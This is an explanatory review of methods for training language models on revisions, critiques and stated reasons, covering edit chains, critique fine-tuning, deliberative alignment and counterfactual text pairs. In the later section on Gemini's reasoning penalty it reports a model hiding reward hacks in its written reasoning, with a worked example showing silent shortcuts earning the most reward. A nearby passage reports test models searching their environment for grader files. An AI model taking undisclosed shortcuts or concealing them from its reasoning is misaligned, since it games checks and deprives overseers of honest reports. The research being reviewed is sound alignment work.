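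Running one pair of responses through several settings therefore yields several chains, which Liu and colleagues use as extra training data. Adding more of this data did not always improve results. On one dataset, the best results came from adding two or three times the original amount, depending on which reinforcement learning method followed.

### Fine-tuning and two refinements

Software translates the operations into English phrases. The training text then consists of the situation, the bad response, a separator, the edits and the good response, in that order. Liu and colleagues mask everything up to the separator, including the bad response. Applied to the landlord example, with $e$ for the chain of edits that turns the deceptive draft $y_0$ into the honest letter $y_2$, training raises

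$$\log p(e \mid x, y_0) + \log p(y_2 \mid x, y_0, e).$$

The second term should be easy to learn, since the draft and the edits together almost determine the letter. The first term, deciding what to change, is the hard part.

After this fine-tuning, the model's responses were often inoffensive but irrelevant. In one test case, a boy calls his friends pigs because they eat lunch together, and in the model's revision he tells them his favourite ice cream is chocolate. Liu and colleagues therefore added a stage of reinforcement learning to make responses fit the situation. They created negative examples by pairing each situation with a good response to a different situation, and tried two ways of using them.

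In the first, adversarial imitation learning, they train a second model on the negative examples alone and then push the main model away from what the second one would write. At each step the main model maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi^{\text{adv}}(a_t\mid s_t)+\alpha\log\pi^{*}(a_t\mid s_t)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t\,\|\,\pi^{*}_t),$$

where $a_t$ is the next token, $s_t$ the text so far, $\pi^{\text{adv}}$ the second model, $\pi^{*}$ the main model under refinement and $\pi_t$ the main model before it. The term weighted by $\alpha$ keeps the model's own text probable, and the last term limits how far it can drift from its starting point.

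The other refinement, value modelling, trains a classifier to tell positive examples from negative ones and uses its output as the reward, with a bonus for keeping the model's choices varied. The name is misleading because the positive and negative examples both end in good responses, and differ only in whether the response belongs to the situation. The classifier therefore learns to reward relevance, but doesn't learn to tell right from wrong.

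### Results on three value datasets

Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 medium, a model with about 345 million parameters, on three datasets. Moral Stories has 20,000 situations, each with an immoral and a moral action. MIC has 38,000 chatbot replies, labelled by how well they follow moral rules of thumb. A subset of ETHICS has about 25,000 everyday requests, with acceptable and unacceptable excuses for refusing them. At test time, the model received a situation and a bad response and had to produce a better one. In all, 297 people in the United States rated how much better the edited responses aligned with human values than the originals, from 1 (not at all) to 7.

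| Method | Moral Stories | MIC | ETHICS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on good and bad responses | 2.48 | 2.88 | 2.11 |
| Data filtering (good responses only) | 2.70 | 2.51 | 3.90 |
| DExperts | 4.47 | 4.68 | 4.30 |
| InstructGPT, 1.3 billion parameters | 4.20 | 3.92 | 3.06 |
| Edits alone | 3.80 | 4.87 | 3.86 |
| Edits with adversarial imitation | 4.55 | 5.40 | 5.04 |
| Edits with value modelling | 4.85 | 5.48 | 5.57 |

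DExperts steers GPT-2 token by token, using one model trained on good responses and another trained on bad ones. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, was prompted to make the response consistent with morality.

The full method scored highest on every dataset, but the edits were only part of the reason. Without reinforcement learning, training on edits clearly beat data filtering on two datasets, did not beat it on ETHICS, and lost to DExperts on two of the three. Value modelling then added between 0.6 and 1.7 points even though it rewarded only relevance, so raters presumably gave low alignment scores to responses that ignored the situation, even harmless ones.

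Ratings also depended on the rater. Participants who leaned Republican gave lower alignment scores than those who leaned Democratic.

Data filtering is the closest method in the table to final-only training, but the comparison is unfair to it because the test gives every model a bad response to repair, and the data-filtered model never practised repairing anything. A model trained only on honest letters might write one whenever a tenant asks for help, yet do badly when the prompt already contains the story about the damp treatment. The data-filtered model's score of 2.70 on Moral Stories therefore doesn't measure how well it would answer from scratch.

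The ablation without edits is a fairer comparison, because Liu and colleagues trained that version to go straight from the bad response to the good one, as in ordinary editor training. They tested models trained on each of the three datasets on two new ones: 299 items from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and 178 items on being helpful, honest and harmless. Removing the edits lowered performance substantially, especially in models that had trained for less than one pass through the data. With the edits and reinforcement learning, models trained on Moral Stories or MIC overtook InstructGPT on TruthfulQA after about a quarter of a pass. Training on ETHICS, however, brought little benefit on the helpful, honest and harmless items.

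This is rare evidence that revision steps help with values a model has not trained on. However, the edits may have helped for reasons other than teaching the model about values. A model trained with edits also writes them out at test time, so it does more computation before answering, as in Jin and colleagues' comparison of full sequences and revised answers. The edits also add text to every example, and each pair of responses can appear with several chains of edits. At the same point in a pass through the data, the model trained with edits has therefore trained on more text, which could explain why its lead was largest early on.

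Like all editor training, Second Thoughts doesn't train first answers directly, so any improvement in them depends on generalisation. It could produce a model that is excellent at correcting deceptive messages but still invents the damp treatment when a tenant asks for help.

Model size also limits the evidence. Much of the method exists to keep GPT-2 medium on topic, which is hardly a problem for current models. Current models can also revise an answer on request without special training, so explicit edits may add less for them, just as written critiques made little difference to large models' revisions in Constitutional AI.

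The edits also don't include the reviser's reasons, because an algorithm computes them from two finished texts. Replacing "kept" with "returned" is the same edit whether the reviser cares about the cashier or just prefers longer words. In one published example of what can go wrong, a person asked to brush their teeth before bed objects that they don't like minty toothpaste. The model's edits remove the negative and produce "But minty toothpaste tastes good", which is more cheerful but no better as an answer.

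A person can correct the written chain of edits. On Moral Stories, annotators changed the edits behind such errors and the model completed the rest. The results scored 5.28 for alignment, compared with 4.56 for InstructGPT after annotators rewrote its prompts. Edits are therefore useful for supervising a model, even if they turn out to teach it little.

### Sequences of whole answers

Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2024), in *Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback*, also put a worse and a better text in one sequence, but without any edits between them. A typical training text contains a question, then "a bad answer is" followed by the worse answer, then "a good answer is" followed by the better one. These labels come from fixed templates that the researchers filled in using human ratings. A loss mask excludes the labels from the training loss, and some templates put the bad answer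 last, so the model learns to write bad answers, but only after a label that calls for one.

Chain of Hindsight is a more useful test of first answers than Second Thoughts, because the trained model receives only the label for a good answer and has no bad answer to work from. In the main experiments, 75 people compared its replies with those of other models on held-out conversations from a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. On harmlessness, they preferred Chain of Hindsight in 44.0% of comparisons and supervised fine-tuning on the better answers in 18.6%, and called the rest ties. On helpfulness, the figures were 34.7% and 19.6%.

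That gap could reflect the use of bad answers as well as good ones, so Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel also trained a model on labelled answers of both kinds, shown one at a time. Judges still preferred the model trained on sequences for harmlessness, by 42.4% to 22.4%. Seeing the two answers together therefore seems to teach a model something that seeing them separately does not. The wording of the feedback mattered much less. When the researchers reduced it to a plain good or bad mark, 74.3% of comparisons with the full version ended in a tie.

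A worse answer and the better one that follows it often share most of their words, so a model trained this way can lower its loss by copying the first answer instead of learning what makes the second one better. Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel randomly hid up to 5% of the earlier tokens to discourage copying. Copying would lower the loss even more if a revision changed only one sentence of a long letter.

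Chain of Hindsight did slightly worse than supervised fine-tuning on small models and better on larger ones, which is some reason to think that training on sequences can work better than results from GPT-2 medium suggest. But each of its answer pairs consisted of two separate attempts that people had ranked, not an answer and its revision. The test conversations also came from the same dataset as the training data, so the results provide little evidence about new situations.

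Ruibo Liu, the first author of Second Thoughts, later led a project that used real revisions. In *Training Socially Aligned Language Models in Simulated Human Society*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) had language models play 100 members of a society. One member answered a contentious question, others rated the answer and explained their ratings, and the first member then revised it. The researchers built 169,000 examples from these exchanges and used them to train a 7-billion-parameter model in three stages. The model learned to favour highly rated answers over lower-rated ones, then to write feedback, and finally to respond to a bad answer with feedback and a better answer.

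One baseline was the same starting model fine-tuned only on the simulation's good answers. Most of the tests, unlike those in Second Thoughts, did not give the model a bad answer to repair. Liu, Yang and colleagues report that feedback and revisions made their model significantly more robust to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's training. But their adversarial test appends a bad answer to the request, much as the third training stage does. The full method also combines ratings, feedback and revisions, so its lead over the baseline can't be attributed to the revisions alone.

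### Separate correctors

If a model trained on edits is mainly good at repair, a developer might use it only for that. Aligner does so with whole answers. Lou, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Stream Aligner*, correct one sentence at a time. The main model writes a sentence, and a small corrector either copies it or rewrites it. The main model then continues from the corrected text. The corrector's loss is

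$$-\log \mathcal{A}(y^2 \mid y^1,\, q+p),$$

where $q$ is the question, $p$ the answer so far, $y^1$ the main model's next sentence and $y^2$ the corrected one. To make the training data, stronger models followed the rule "Rewrite the bad, improve the neutral, and keep the good."

Correcting early has an advantage over correcting a finished answer. If the corrector removes the first sentence about the damp treatment, the main model no longer has a lie to build on and may write an honest letter by itself.

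Lou and colleagues paired a 2-billion-parameter corrector with a 70-billion-parameter chat model and had GPT-4 compare the corrected answers with the chat model's originals. With seven rounds of correction, they report improvements of 41.2% in helpfulness and 36.0% in harmlessness, measured as the share of wins minus the share of losses. With fewer rounds, the corrected answers were more helpful than the originals, but GPT-4 judged them less harmless in six of seven settings. Lou and colleagues attribute the swings to unstable evaluation, though a developer who stopped after two rounds would still have had reason to worry about harmlessness.

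In mathematics, the corrector raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 5.8 points, while training the model on the same prompts lowered it by 0.5 points with supervised fine-tuning and raised it by 0.3 with DPO. These figures suggest that it can be easier to train a good editor than to improve a model's own answers. But as with Aligner, the main model never changes. Lou and colleagues also expect small correctors to struggle with very difficult inputs unlike their training data, which is where sound values matter most.

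A developer can pass a reviser model's skill on to the main model. *Self-Evolution Fine-Tuning for Policy Optimization* (2024) trains a reviser on worse and better answers, uses it to improve the main model's answers to new prompts, and fine-tunes the main model on the improved answers. Only the reviser learns directly from the edits, since the main model is trained on just the final answers.

### Edit sequences in code

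Code offers cleaner comparisons, because researchers can run a program to see whether it works. Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2024), in *Training Language Models on Synthetic Edit Sequences Improves Code Synthesis*, took finished programs and worked backwards to invent a history for each. Their algorithm, LintSeq, relies on a linter, a tool that checks code for errors without running it. It works as follows:

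1. Delete a line of the program at random.
2. Run the linter, and delete any other lines that the first deletion has broken. Repeat until there are no new errors.
3. Return to step 1 until no lines remain.
4. Reverse the order of the shrinking programs, and record the difference between each one and the next.

For example, a program might set a price, compute the tax on that price and print a greeting. If the algorithm deletes the price line first, it also deletes the tax line, which would otherwise refer to a price that no longer exists. It then deletes the greeting, the only line left. Reversing these deletions gives an edit history that inserts the greeting first, then the price and tax lines together.

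Piterbarg and colleagues generated five such histories for each of about 89,000 programs. They then fine-tuned pairs of models for the same number of steps, with one model in each pair trained on the histories and the other on the whole programs. The table gives the percentage of short Python problems that their two smallest models solved on the first attempt.

| Model and test | Whole programs | Edit sequences |
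|---|---|---|
| 150 million parameters, HumanEval | 9.1 | 12.8 |
| 400 million parameters, HumanEval | 11.3 | 13.4 |
| 150 million parameters, MBPP | 11.5 | 13.6 |
| 400 million parameters, MBPP | 15.5 | 19.4 |

The standard errors are around 2 points, so no single row is conclusive. Across four larger models, with 2.6 to 14 billion parameters, training on edit sequences raised average scores by 2.3 points on HumanEval, 4.3 on MBPP and between 1 and 3 on two harder tests. The advantage grew when models could make many attempts, because those trained on edits wrote more varied programs.

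The benefit came partly from the structure of the edits, not just from splitting a text into pieces. When Piterbarg and colleagues deleted random lines without consulting the linter, first-attempt scores were 24% to 30% lower than with LintSeq.

Two lessons plausibly carry over to values. The first is that training on steps can improve what a model writes from scratch, at least when it writes in steps, since the models began from an instruction and an empty file. The second is that edits should probably follow the structure of the material. Second Thoughts uses the shortest sequence of edits between two strings of words, which may split a moral change into fragments that mean little on their own. An edit that replaces the whole lie to the landlord with the request for permission would be closer to what LintSeq does.

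The rest of the analogy is weak. LintSeq's intermediate programs are incomplete, but the linter finds no new errors in them, and every edit is an insertion. To fix a deceptive message, a model has to recognise something wrong and remove it, rather than finish an incomplete draft, and no linter can check whether a message is honest. The gain in variety may not help either, because a programmer can generate a hundred programs and keep one that passes the tests, whereas an assistant's values have to hold in the single answer a user receives.

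Security flaws are closer to the problem of values, since a program can do what the user asked and still expose people to harm. In *Autoregressive, Yet Revisable*, Yang, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained models to stop while writing code, repeat a vulnerable passage and write a replacement. They took about 1,000 examples from public records of real vulnerabilities and their fixes. The task descriptions did not mention security, so the models had to notice the flaws unprompted.

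They also trained a model on only the final, repaired functions from the same data. In tests designed to elicit vulnerable code, automated checkers judged 64.4% of C programs secure before training, 66.5% after training on the final functions alone, and 73.8% after training on the revisions. For C++, the figures were 76.0%, 78.2% and 83.5%. This is the closest published comparison of the two methods for something resembling a value.

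The revision-trained model still had an extra chance to fix its mistakes during the test. It revised 19% of its programs, and the checkers were run only on the repaired versions, so we can't tell from the scores whether its first drafts became any safer. They might have become less safe, because the loss Yang and colleagues describe covers the whole trajectory, including the vulnerable code. Even with the repairs, the model needed only about 6% more output than the one trained on final code.

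The same training, which used only C and C++, also made this model's code more secure in C#, Java, JavaScript and Python. Two other base models did worse than before in some of these languages. Yang and colleagues used only C and C++ to compare training on revisions with training on final code alone, so it remains unknown which transfers better to other languages.

Researchers have recently applied the idea to general text. *AutoIndexer* (Ishida, Luong and colleagues, 2026) corrupted ordinary text with random edits and trained an 8-billion-parameter model to undo them, with a loss mask over the corrupted words. On most standard tests, the model scored within about two points of the same model fine-tuned conventionally on the same amount of data. It did better on one version of HumanEval, scoring 59.2% against 51.2%. *Causal Edit Serialization* (Robinson, 2026) trained much smaller models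 to write edits, and at the largest size ordinary text prediction was about 1.9% worse. Learning to undo random edits appears to leave a model's other abilities largely intact but do little to improve its direct answers.

Such comparisons also depend on what the researchers hold equal. *Reviser* (2026) trained an editing model and a full rewriter on the same examples, in the same order and for the same number of steps, but the editing model had fewer tokens to learn from because it doesn't write out the unchanged text. In *Second Thoughts*, the editing model has more tokens to learn from because it writes both the edits and the full answer.

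Ishida and colleagues also measured which faults their model could find. It exactly restored 53 of 100 passages with surplus words, 18 of 100 with wrong words, and only 10 of 100 with missing words. It made no edit in 57 of the passages with missing words. The curt refusal to the tenant is also faulty because of what it leaves out. Nothing in "I can't help with this" is false or harmful, so an editor that looks for bad text would leave it unchanged.

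## Training on critiques and stated reasons

The edits in Second Thoughts record what changed between two answers but not why. A critique gives the reason. In critique-only training, the model learns to write critiques and no other text, so its answers will improve only if learning to judge answers also changes how it writes them.

### Critique Fine-Tuning

In mathematics, training a model to judge answers does improve its own answers. *Critique Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Yue and Chen, 2025) used 50,000 questions from a collection of educational and quiz material that was about two thirds mathematics. Language models had extracted and tidied the answer to each question without checking it. OpenAI's GPT-4o then wrote a critique of every answer, ending with a verdict of right or wrong. For example, one answer about cell division attributes the production of eggs and sperm to mitosis. GPT-4o accepts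 the rest of the answer, explains that these cells come from meiosis, and concludes that the answer is wrong. It judged about 56% of the answers correct, so the model in training also learned to approve answers.

With $x$ for the question, $y$ for the unreliable answer and $c$ for the critique, the loss is

$$-\log \pi_\theta(c \mid x, y).$$

At test time the model answers new questions directly, without revising a draft or writing a critique. Its scores therefore don't benefit from extra writing, unlike the scores in Second Thoughts and in Jin and colleagues' comparison.

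The alternatives were three kinds of supervised fine-tuning, each on 50,000 examples: the original answers, answers GPT-4o had judged correct, and new answers GPT-4o wrote to the same questions. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on six mathematics benchmarks for three 7-billion-parameter models.

| Starting model | Before training | Original answers | Approved answers | GPT-4o's answers | Critiques |
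|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 20.3 | 16.1 | 21.8 | 24.0 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.4 | 20.2 | 38.2 | 36.8 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8 | 35.1 | 40.4 | 50.4 | 57.1 |

Critique training beat the best alternative by 3.5, 10.4 and 6.7 points, which Wang and colleagues summarise as 4 to 10%. The last two columns are the fairest comparison because they share the same questions and teacher and differ only in the kind of text.

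Qwen2.5-7B scored slightly lower after training on GPT-4o's answers than it had before. Critiques may work better partly because they don't push a capable model to copy another model's way of solving problems. This explanation fits an ablation in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average fell from 57.1 to 54.8 when the researchers mixed 50,000 high-quality worked solutions into the critiques, and to 51.6 when they trained on the two in separate stages.

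Their other ablations used the same model. Length doesn't explain the gain, since training on critiques about as long as ordinary answers still produced an average of 55.2. Training on critiques from GPT-4o-mini, a weaker teacher, gave 52.0, slightly more than training on the stronger teacher's solutions. Critiques of answers from the dataset (57.1) worked about as well as critiques of answers from the model in training (55.1). The dataset that gave the worst result when the model imitated its answers (35.1) gave the best result when the model trained on GPT-4o's critiques of them. This might somewhat encourage developers who have many flawed drafts and few good answers.

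Wang and colleagues checked 50 of the critiques by hand and found inaccuracies in about 20%, including objections to sound answers and approval of faulty ones.

The trained model also failed to benefit from criticising itself. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, it scored 78.8% when it answered directly. At the same sampling setting, it scored 77.2% when it critiqued its answer in the same pass, and 77.9% when it critiqued separately and could try again up to eight times. One problem was to count the ways to choose one of four bowls and one of four glasses. The model approved an answer of 1, and on another attempt it rejected the correct answer of 16. Critique training improved the model's answers but did not make it a reliable critic of itself, so it is doubtful that the answers improved because the model was silently checking its work.

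### Training on the critique and the revision

In *Double-Checker*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) wanted a model that could use its own critiques. They started with two models that already reasoned at length before answering. When asked to critique its own solutions, the 7-billion-parameter model gave an informative critique in 0% of cases, and the 32-billion-parameter model did so in 8.5%.

Each of their critique examples begins with a question and a summary of a first solution, neither of which carries any loss. The model trains on what follows: a critique, fresh reasoning and a revised solution. Writing $y_0$ for the first solution and $y_1$ for the reasoning and revision together, the loss is

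$$-\log \pi_\theta(c, y_1 \mid x, y_0).$$

Xu and colleagues told the model that wrote the critiques whether each first answer was right, and they kept a revision only if it reached the correct answer. If the first answer was already right, the critique confirmed it and a stock text replaced the revision. Questions about values have no answer key, so someone has to decide whether the message to the landlord is acceptable before anyone can tell a good critique of it from a bad one.

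The training set had only 1,730 examples, including some ordinary direct solutions. At test time the model answers, critiques and revises until it approves the answer in its critique or reaches a limit. Across four mathematics benchmarks and one science benchmark, the smaller model's average rose from 51.1% to 61.9%, compared with 53.9% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same problems. The larger model's rose from 64.3% to 75.4%, compared with 71.6%.

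These averages include the extra rounds of writing, but Xu and colleagues also scored the first answers alone. On AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, the smaller model's first answers were right 57.3% of the time, compared with 57.1% after ordinary fine-tuning. The larger model scored 77.7% compared with 74.6%, a difference of about one problem. On GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, the smaller model's first answers scored 33.3% compared with 24.2%. This gain is hard to interpret because guessing among GPQA's four options would score 25% and the original model scored only 20.7%, so many of the original model's answers were probably unfinished or unreadable to the automatic marker. The critique-trained model wrote shorter first answers than the conventionally trained one, which would have helped it finish.

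Without the direct solutions, the smaller model averaged 52.8%, less than with ordinary fine-tuning, and Xu and colleagues believe that it lost some of its ability to solve problems from scratch. This seems to conflict with the finding in *Critique Fine-Tuning* that mixing in worked solutions reduces the benefit of critiques, but the starting models may explain the difference. Xu and colleagues' models had already learned to reason at length, so they had more ability to lose when no training example began with a question alone. A developer working on values usually starts from a model with good habits to preserve, so a mixture of critiques and direct answers is safer.

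Training on longer trajectories didn't help. Xu and colleagues added fewer than 400 examples that, like the landlord letter, had needed two rounds of critique, and the smaller model's average fell from 61.9% to 61.2%. They suspect the addition was too small to matter.

### Reasoning about a written policy

*Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) introduced the best-known method of teaching values through stated reasons, which uses reasoning about a request instead of criticism of a draft. It suits models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The developer puts a written safety policy in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of a conversation, and samples reasoning and answers for a range of requests. A judge model discards the bad samples. The developer then removes the policy from the prompt and trains the model on the remaining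 reasoning and answers.

Let $s$ be the policy, $r$ the reasoning and $y$ the answer. The samples come from $\pi(r, y \mid s, x)$, but the training loss is

$$-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, r).$$

The policy doesn't appear in the loss. To assign the reasoning a high probability, the model has to reproduce from the request alone what it wrote when the policy was in its context, so its parameters must encode some of the policy's content. Kutasov and colleagues used the same technique with their honeypot transcripts. The second term in the loss trains the model to give the right answer after the right reasons, which critique-only training does not do.

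Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a version with an additional step. Beam is an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. The judge discarded samples that complied with harmful requests or refused harmless ones. A second model then rewrote the reasoning in the remaining samples so that it read as general deliberation about safety principles rather than a recitation of the policy. If the original reasoning about the tenant's request cited a rule against helping to deceive third parties, the rewrite might say that the landlord would be agreeing to postpone the inspection based on false information.

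This applies final-only training to the reasoning text. The recitation is a draft, the deliberation is its revision, and the model trains only on the revision. The training data doesn't include the two together, so the model cannot learn from it why the second model preferred the deliberation.

The rewriting also replaces the reasoning that originally led to the answer with reasoning that another model wrote afterwards. Training on the new pair may well teach the model to act on the new reasons, but the text is no longer a record of how any model reached that answer.

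Reflection AI built the dataset in rounds. In each round, its researchers trained a model, generated prompts that made it comply with harmful requests or refuse harmless ones, and added those prompts to the data. The safety examples made up 1.6% of the fine-tuning data for a dedicated safety and alignment model. The researchers later merged that model's behaviour with the skills of a separately trained model. The final Beam model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones.

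Those rates don't isolate the effect of the reasoning text, because two later stages changed them. Reinforcement learning raised the refusal of harmful requests by 8.3% in relative terms and lowered compliance with harmless ones by 10.5%, and the merger then reversed much of this. Reflection AI's account of the safety training doesn't compare rewritten reasoning with the original. The rewriting step mattered a great deal in *Teaching Claude Why*, which is a reason to expect some effect, but the rewriting there covered the response itself.

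### Good critiques and unchanged behaviour

The main objection to training on critiques and stated reasons is that a model may learn to write good critiques without acting on them. A model can satisfy the critique-only loss perfectly by condemning the damp treatment in one conversation and still invent it in the next. It can easily tell the two situations apart, because one prompt contains a draft to assess and the other contains a tenant's request for help. Even in Constitutional AI, large models' critiques did little to improve the revisions that followed.

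The objection applies less to deliberative alignment, because the training text includes the good answer, but the method may still leave older tendencies in place. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) traces unsafe behaviour in reasoning models to their base models.

Models' actions can also differ from what they write without any training on critiques. Reflection AI examined the reasoning and actions of several models during a test of DNA design. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash often speculated about how an automated grader would score its work, but rarely searched its environment for information about the grader, so someone reading only its reasoning would have expected more searching. Beam was one of the two models that searched most, and it looked for filenames that suggested rubrics, tests or expected answers. No model found information that could have helped it.

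### The penalty on Gemini's reasoning

Training can also widen the gap. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacks (shortcuts that score well without doing the task as intended) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of the model's shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

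Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The 61% refers to how often hacking-related terms appeared. Over the same run, solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. In a comparable run after Google hid the model's thoughts, hacking-related language stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in hacking-related language, but weaker evidence that it caused the additional hacking, which might have grown anyway in a run that rewarded results. The run was also small and did not contribute to any production model.

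A made-up example shows how a penalty can have this effect. Suppose a program earns a reward of 1 if it passes its tests, an honest attempt passes 60% of the time, a shortcut always passes, and discussing a shortcut carries a penalty of 0.5.

| What the model does | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Makes an honest attempt | 0.6 |
| Discusses a shortcut and takes it | 0.5 |
| Takes a shortcut without discussing it | 1.0 |

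The penalty makes taking the shortcut openly less rewarding than honest work. But taking it silently still gets the highest reward, and reinforcement learning strengthens whichever behavior gets the highest reward among those the model tries.

Imitation creates no such incentive, because in supervised fine-tuning the target text is fixed in advance and the model gains nothing by finding another way to score well. Training on critiques that identify the lie makes a model more likely to identify lies. The Argon run therefore doesn't imply that training on critiques teaches a model to hide what it does.

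The distinction can blur when developers select the texts. If a developer samples reasoning from a model, discards every sample that mentions a shortcut, and fine-tunes on the rest, the training step is imitation. But the selection favours unstated shortcuts over stated ones, much as the penalty did, and repeating the cycle would strengthen the effect. Beam's judge is less prone to this problem because it selects by whether the model complied or refused. The rewriting step is more worrying because if the second model deletes a passage in which the first considered helping with something harmful, Beam learns to write cleaner deliberation than the first model produced.

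The same pressure could appear if a developer followed critique training with reinforcement learning that scored the critiques. A Double-Checker model stops revising when its own critique approves the answer, so rewarding it for reaching approval quickly would favour lenient critiques. Scoring only the final answer would be safer, and consistent with Google's policy of not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

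### Evidence that reasons can change behaviour

The mathematics results are the best reply to the objection, because nobody asked those models for a critique at test time. There are also signs of an effect beyond mathematics. On MT-Bench, a test of general conversation scored out of 10, Wang and colleagues' critique-trained model scored 6.49, while the best model trained on answers scored 5.41. On a strict test of following instructions, however, it led by only 0.335 to 0.328.

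How far this carries over to values is uncertain, because the failures are different. A model that gets a mathematics problem wrong often lacks some knowledge or skill that a critique can supply. A model that invents the damp treatment can usually explain, when asked, why the message is dishonest. Training has to make that knowledge influence what the model writes when a tenant asks for help, and more critiques of dishonest messages might only make it better at explaining.

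The evidence that stated reasons can have this influence comes from training on texts that put the reasons next to good behaviour, as in de la Fuente and Conmy's experiment with boxed answers and in *Teaching Claude Why*. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team reported that supervised fine-tuning drives Gemini's safety properties. Its tests included checks for unsafe responses, needless refusals and cheating on a coding task. This finding supports the general claim that imitation can change what a model does as well as how it talks, but it doesn't isolate the effect of critiques or reasons.

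A developer can also avoid relying on training on critiques to change behaviour. Following Double-Checker, the training set could include the critique of the deceptive message, the honest letter as its revision, and other honest letters written directly in reply to a request. The loss would then cover the behaviour itself. To test whether the critiques add anything, the developer would need a control model trained on critiques that discuss the same drafts at the same length but object only to spelling and layout. Without this control, a gain could come simply from the extra text, as with de la Fuente and Conmy's neutral sentence.

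## Minimal contrast pairs in text classification: when small edits teach the right feature

A developer can show a model what is wrong with a text without writing a critique, by pairing the text with a version that differs only in the fault. Researchers have tested such minimal contrast pairs most thoroughly in text classification, where a model reads a text and assigns it a label. The first results were very good, and later work explained why the pairs help and why they often fail to.

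### Editing a text until its label flips

For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid crowd workers to edit film reviews. Each worker had to make a negative review positive, or the reverse, while keeping it coherent and changing nothing that didn't need to change. One worker turned a "worst ever" scene into a "wildest ever" one and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. A review took about five minutes and cost $0.65. The researchers then trained classifiers on the originals and the edits together. They called this combined set counterfactually augmented data, because each edit represents the review the writer would have written if they had felt the opposite.

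The table gives the percentage of test reviews that two kinds of classifier labelled correctly. The linear classifier adds up a weight for each word. BERT is an early language model, pretrained on a large body of text.

| Training data | Linear, original reviews | Linear, edited reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, edited reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
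| 1,700 edits | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| Both, 3,400 in all | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |

The linear classifier did no better than guessing on edited reviews when it was trained only on the originals. When trained only on the edited reviews, it did nearly as badly on the originals, so the edited texts weren't simply better data, and the classifier needed both versions of each review. BERT's gaps were much smaller, perhaps because its pretraining had included text that didn't follow film reviewers' habits.

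Tests on edited reviews favour a model trained on edits, so results on other kinds of text are more informative. BERT trained on pairs scored 85.1% on Amazon product reviews, against 80.0% when trained on the same number of original reviews. It scored 82.9% against 79.3% on tweets, and 89.4% against 85.3% on Yelp reviews.

### Why a pair removes a spurious correlation

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and a label that holds in the training data but not in general, because the feature does not determine the label. In the film reviews, "horror" was among the words that most strongly predicted a negative label and "romantic" was among those that predicted a positive one, though neither word expresses an opinion.

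Suppose a training set has 100 reviews, half of them about horror films and half about romances, and reviewers mostly dislike the horror films.

| | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| Horror, originals | 40 | 10 |
| Romance, originals | 10 | 40 |
| Horror, originals and edits | 50 | 50 |
| Romance, originals and edits | 50 | 50 |

A classifier that looks only at the genre gets 80% of the originals right. An editor who makes a negative horror review positive leaves the word "horror" where it was, so the same word now appears once under each label. Once every review has its edited twin, the genre predicts nothing. The same holds for any feature $w$ that the editors leave alone:

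$$P(\text{positive} \mid w) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Nobody has to know in advance which features are spurious. The example also explains the poor results from one half of the data. Among the edits alone, 40 horror reviews are positive and 10 are negative, so horror is now linked to positive reviews as strongly as it was to negative ones before.

*Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020) uses linear regression to suggest why a classifier would use the genre even when the review also contains words like "awful". In the paper's model, a hidden factor influences two features, and only the first of them determines the label. If the first feature is measured exactly, the regression gives the second no weight. If the first is measured with some error, the second gets some weight because it helps predict the first's true value. With every coefficient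 and variance in the model set to 1, adding measurement error of variance 1 lowers the weight on the first feature from 1 to 0.6 and raises the weight on the second from 0 to 0.2. At an error variance of 3, the two weights are equal.

Text has no measurement error, but a classifier that represents its meaning imperfectly is in a similar position, and genre is easier to detect than opinion. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues admit that applying this theoretical model to real language is speculative, but they tested one prediction. Replacing the passages that people had marked as carrying the sentiment with random words lowered a linear classifier's accuracy by about 11% on film reviews and 28.7% on Yelp. Replacing all the other words lowered accuracy by about 10% on film reviews but raised it by 1.5% on Yelp, as we would expect if the classifier had mostly learned about films from those words.

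The first study also covered natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. People who write hypotheses for these datasets tend to use words that hint at the label, so a classifier trained on 8,300 original examples without seeing the premises got 60.2% right, compared with 34.7% for always choosing the most common label. When trained on the same number of examples with edits included, it scored 44.0%. BERT, which saw both sentences, improved from 44.6% to 64.6% on examples with edited premises but lost about four points on the originals.

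### Complete and incomplete edits

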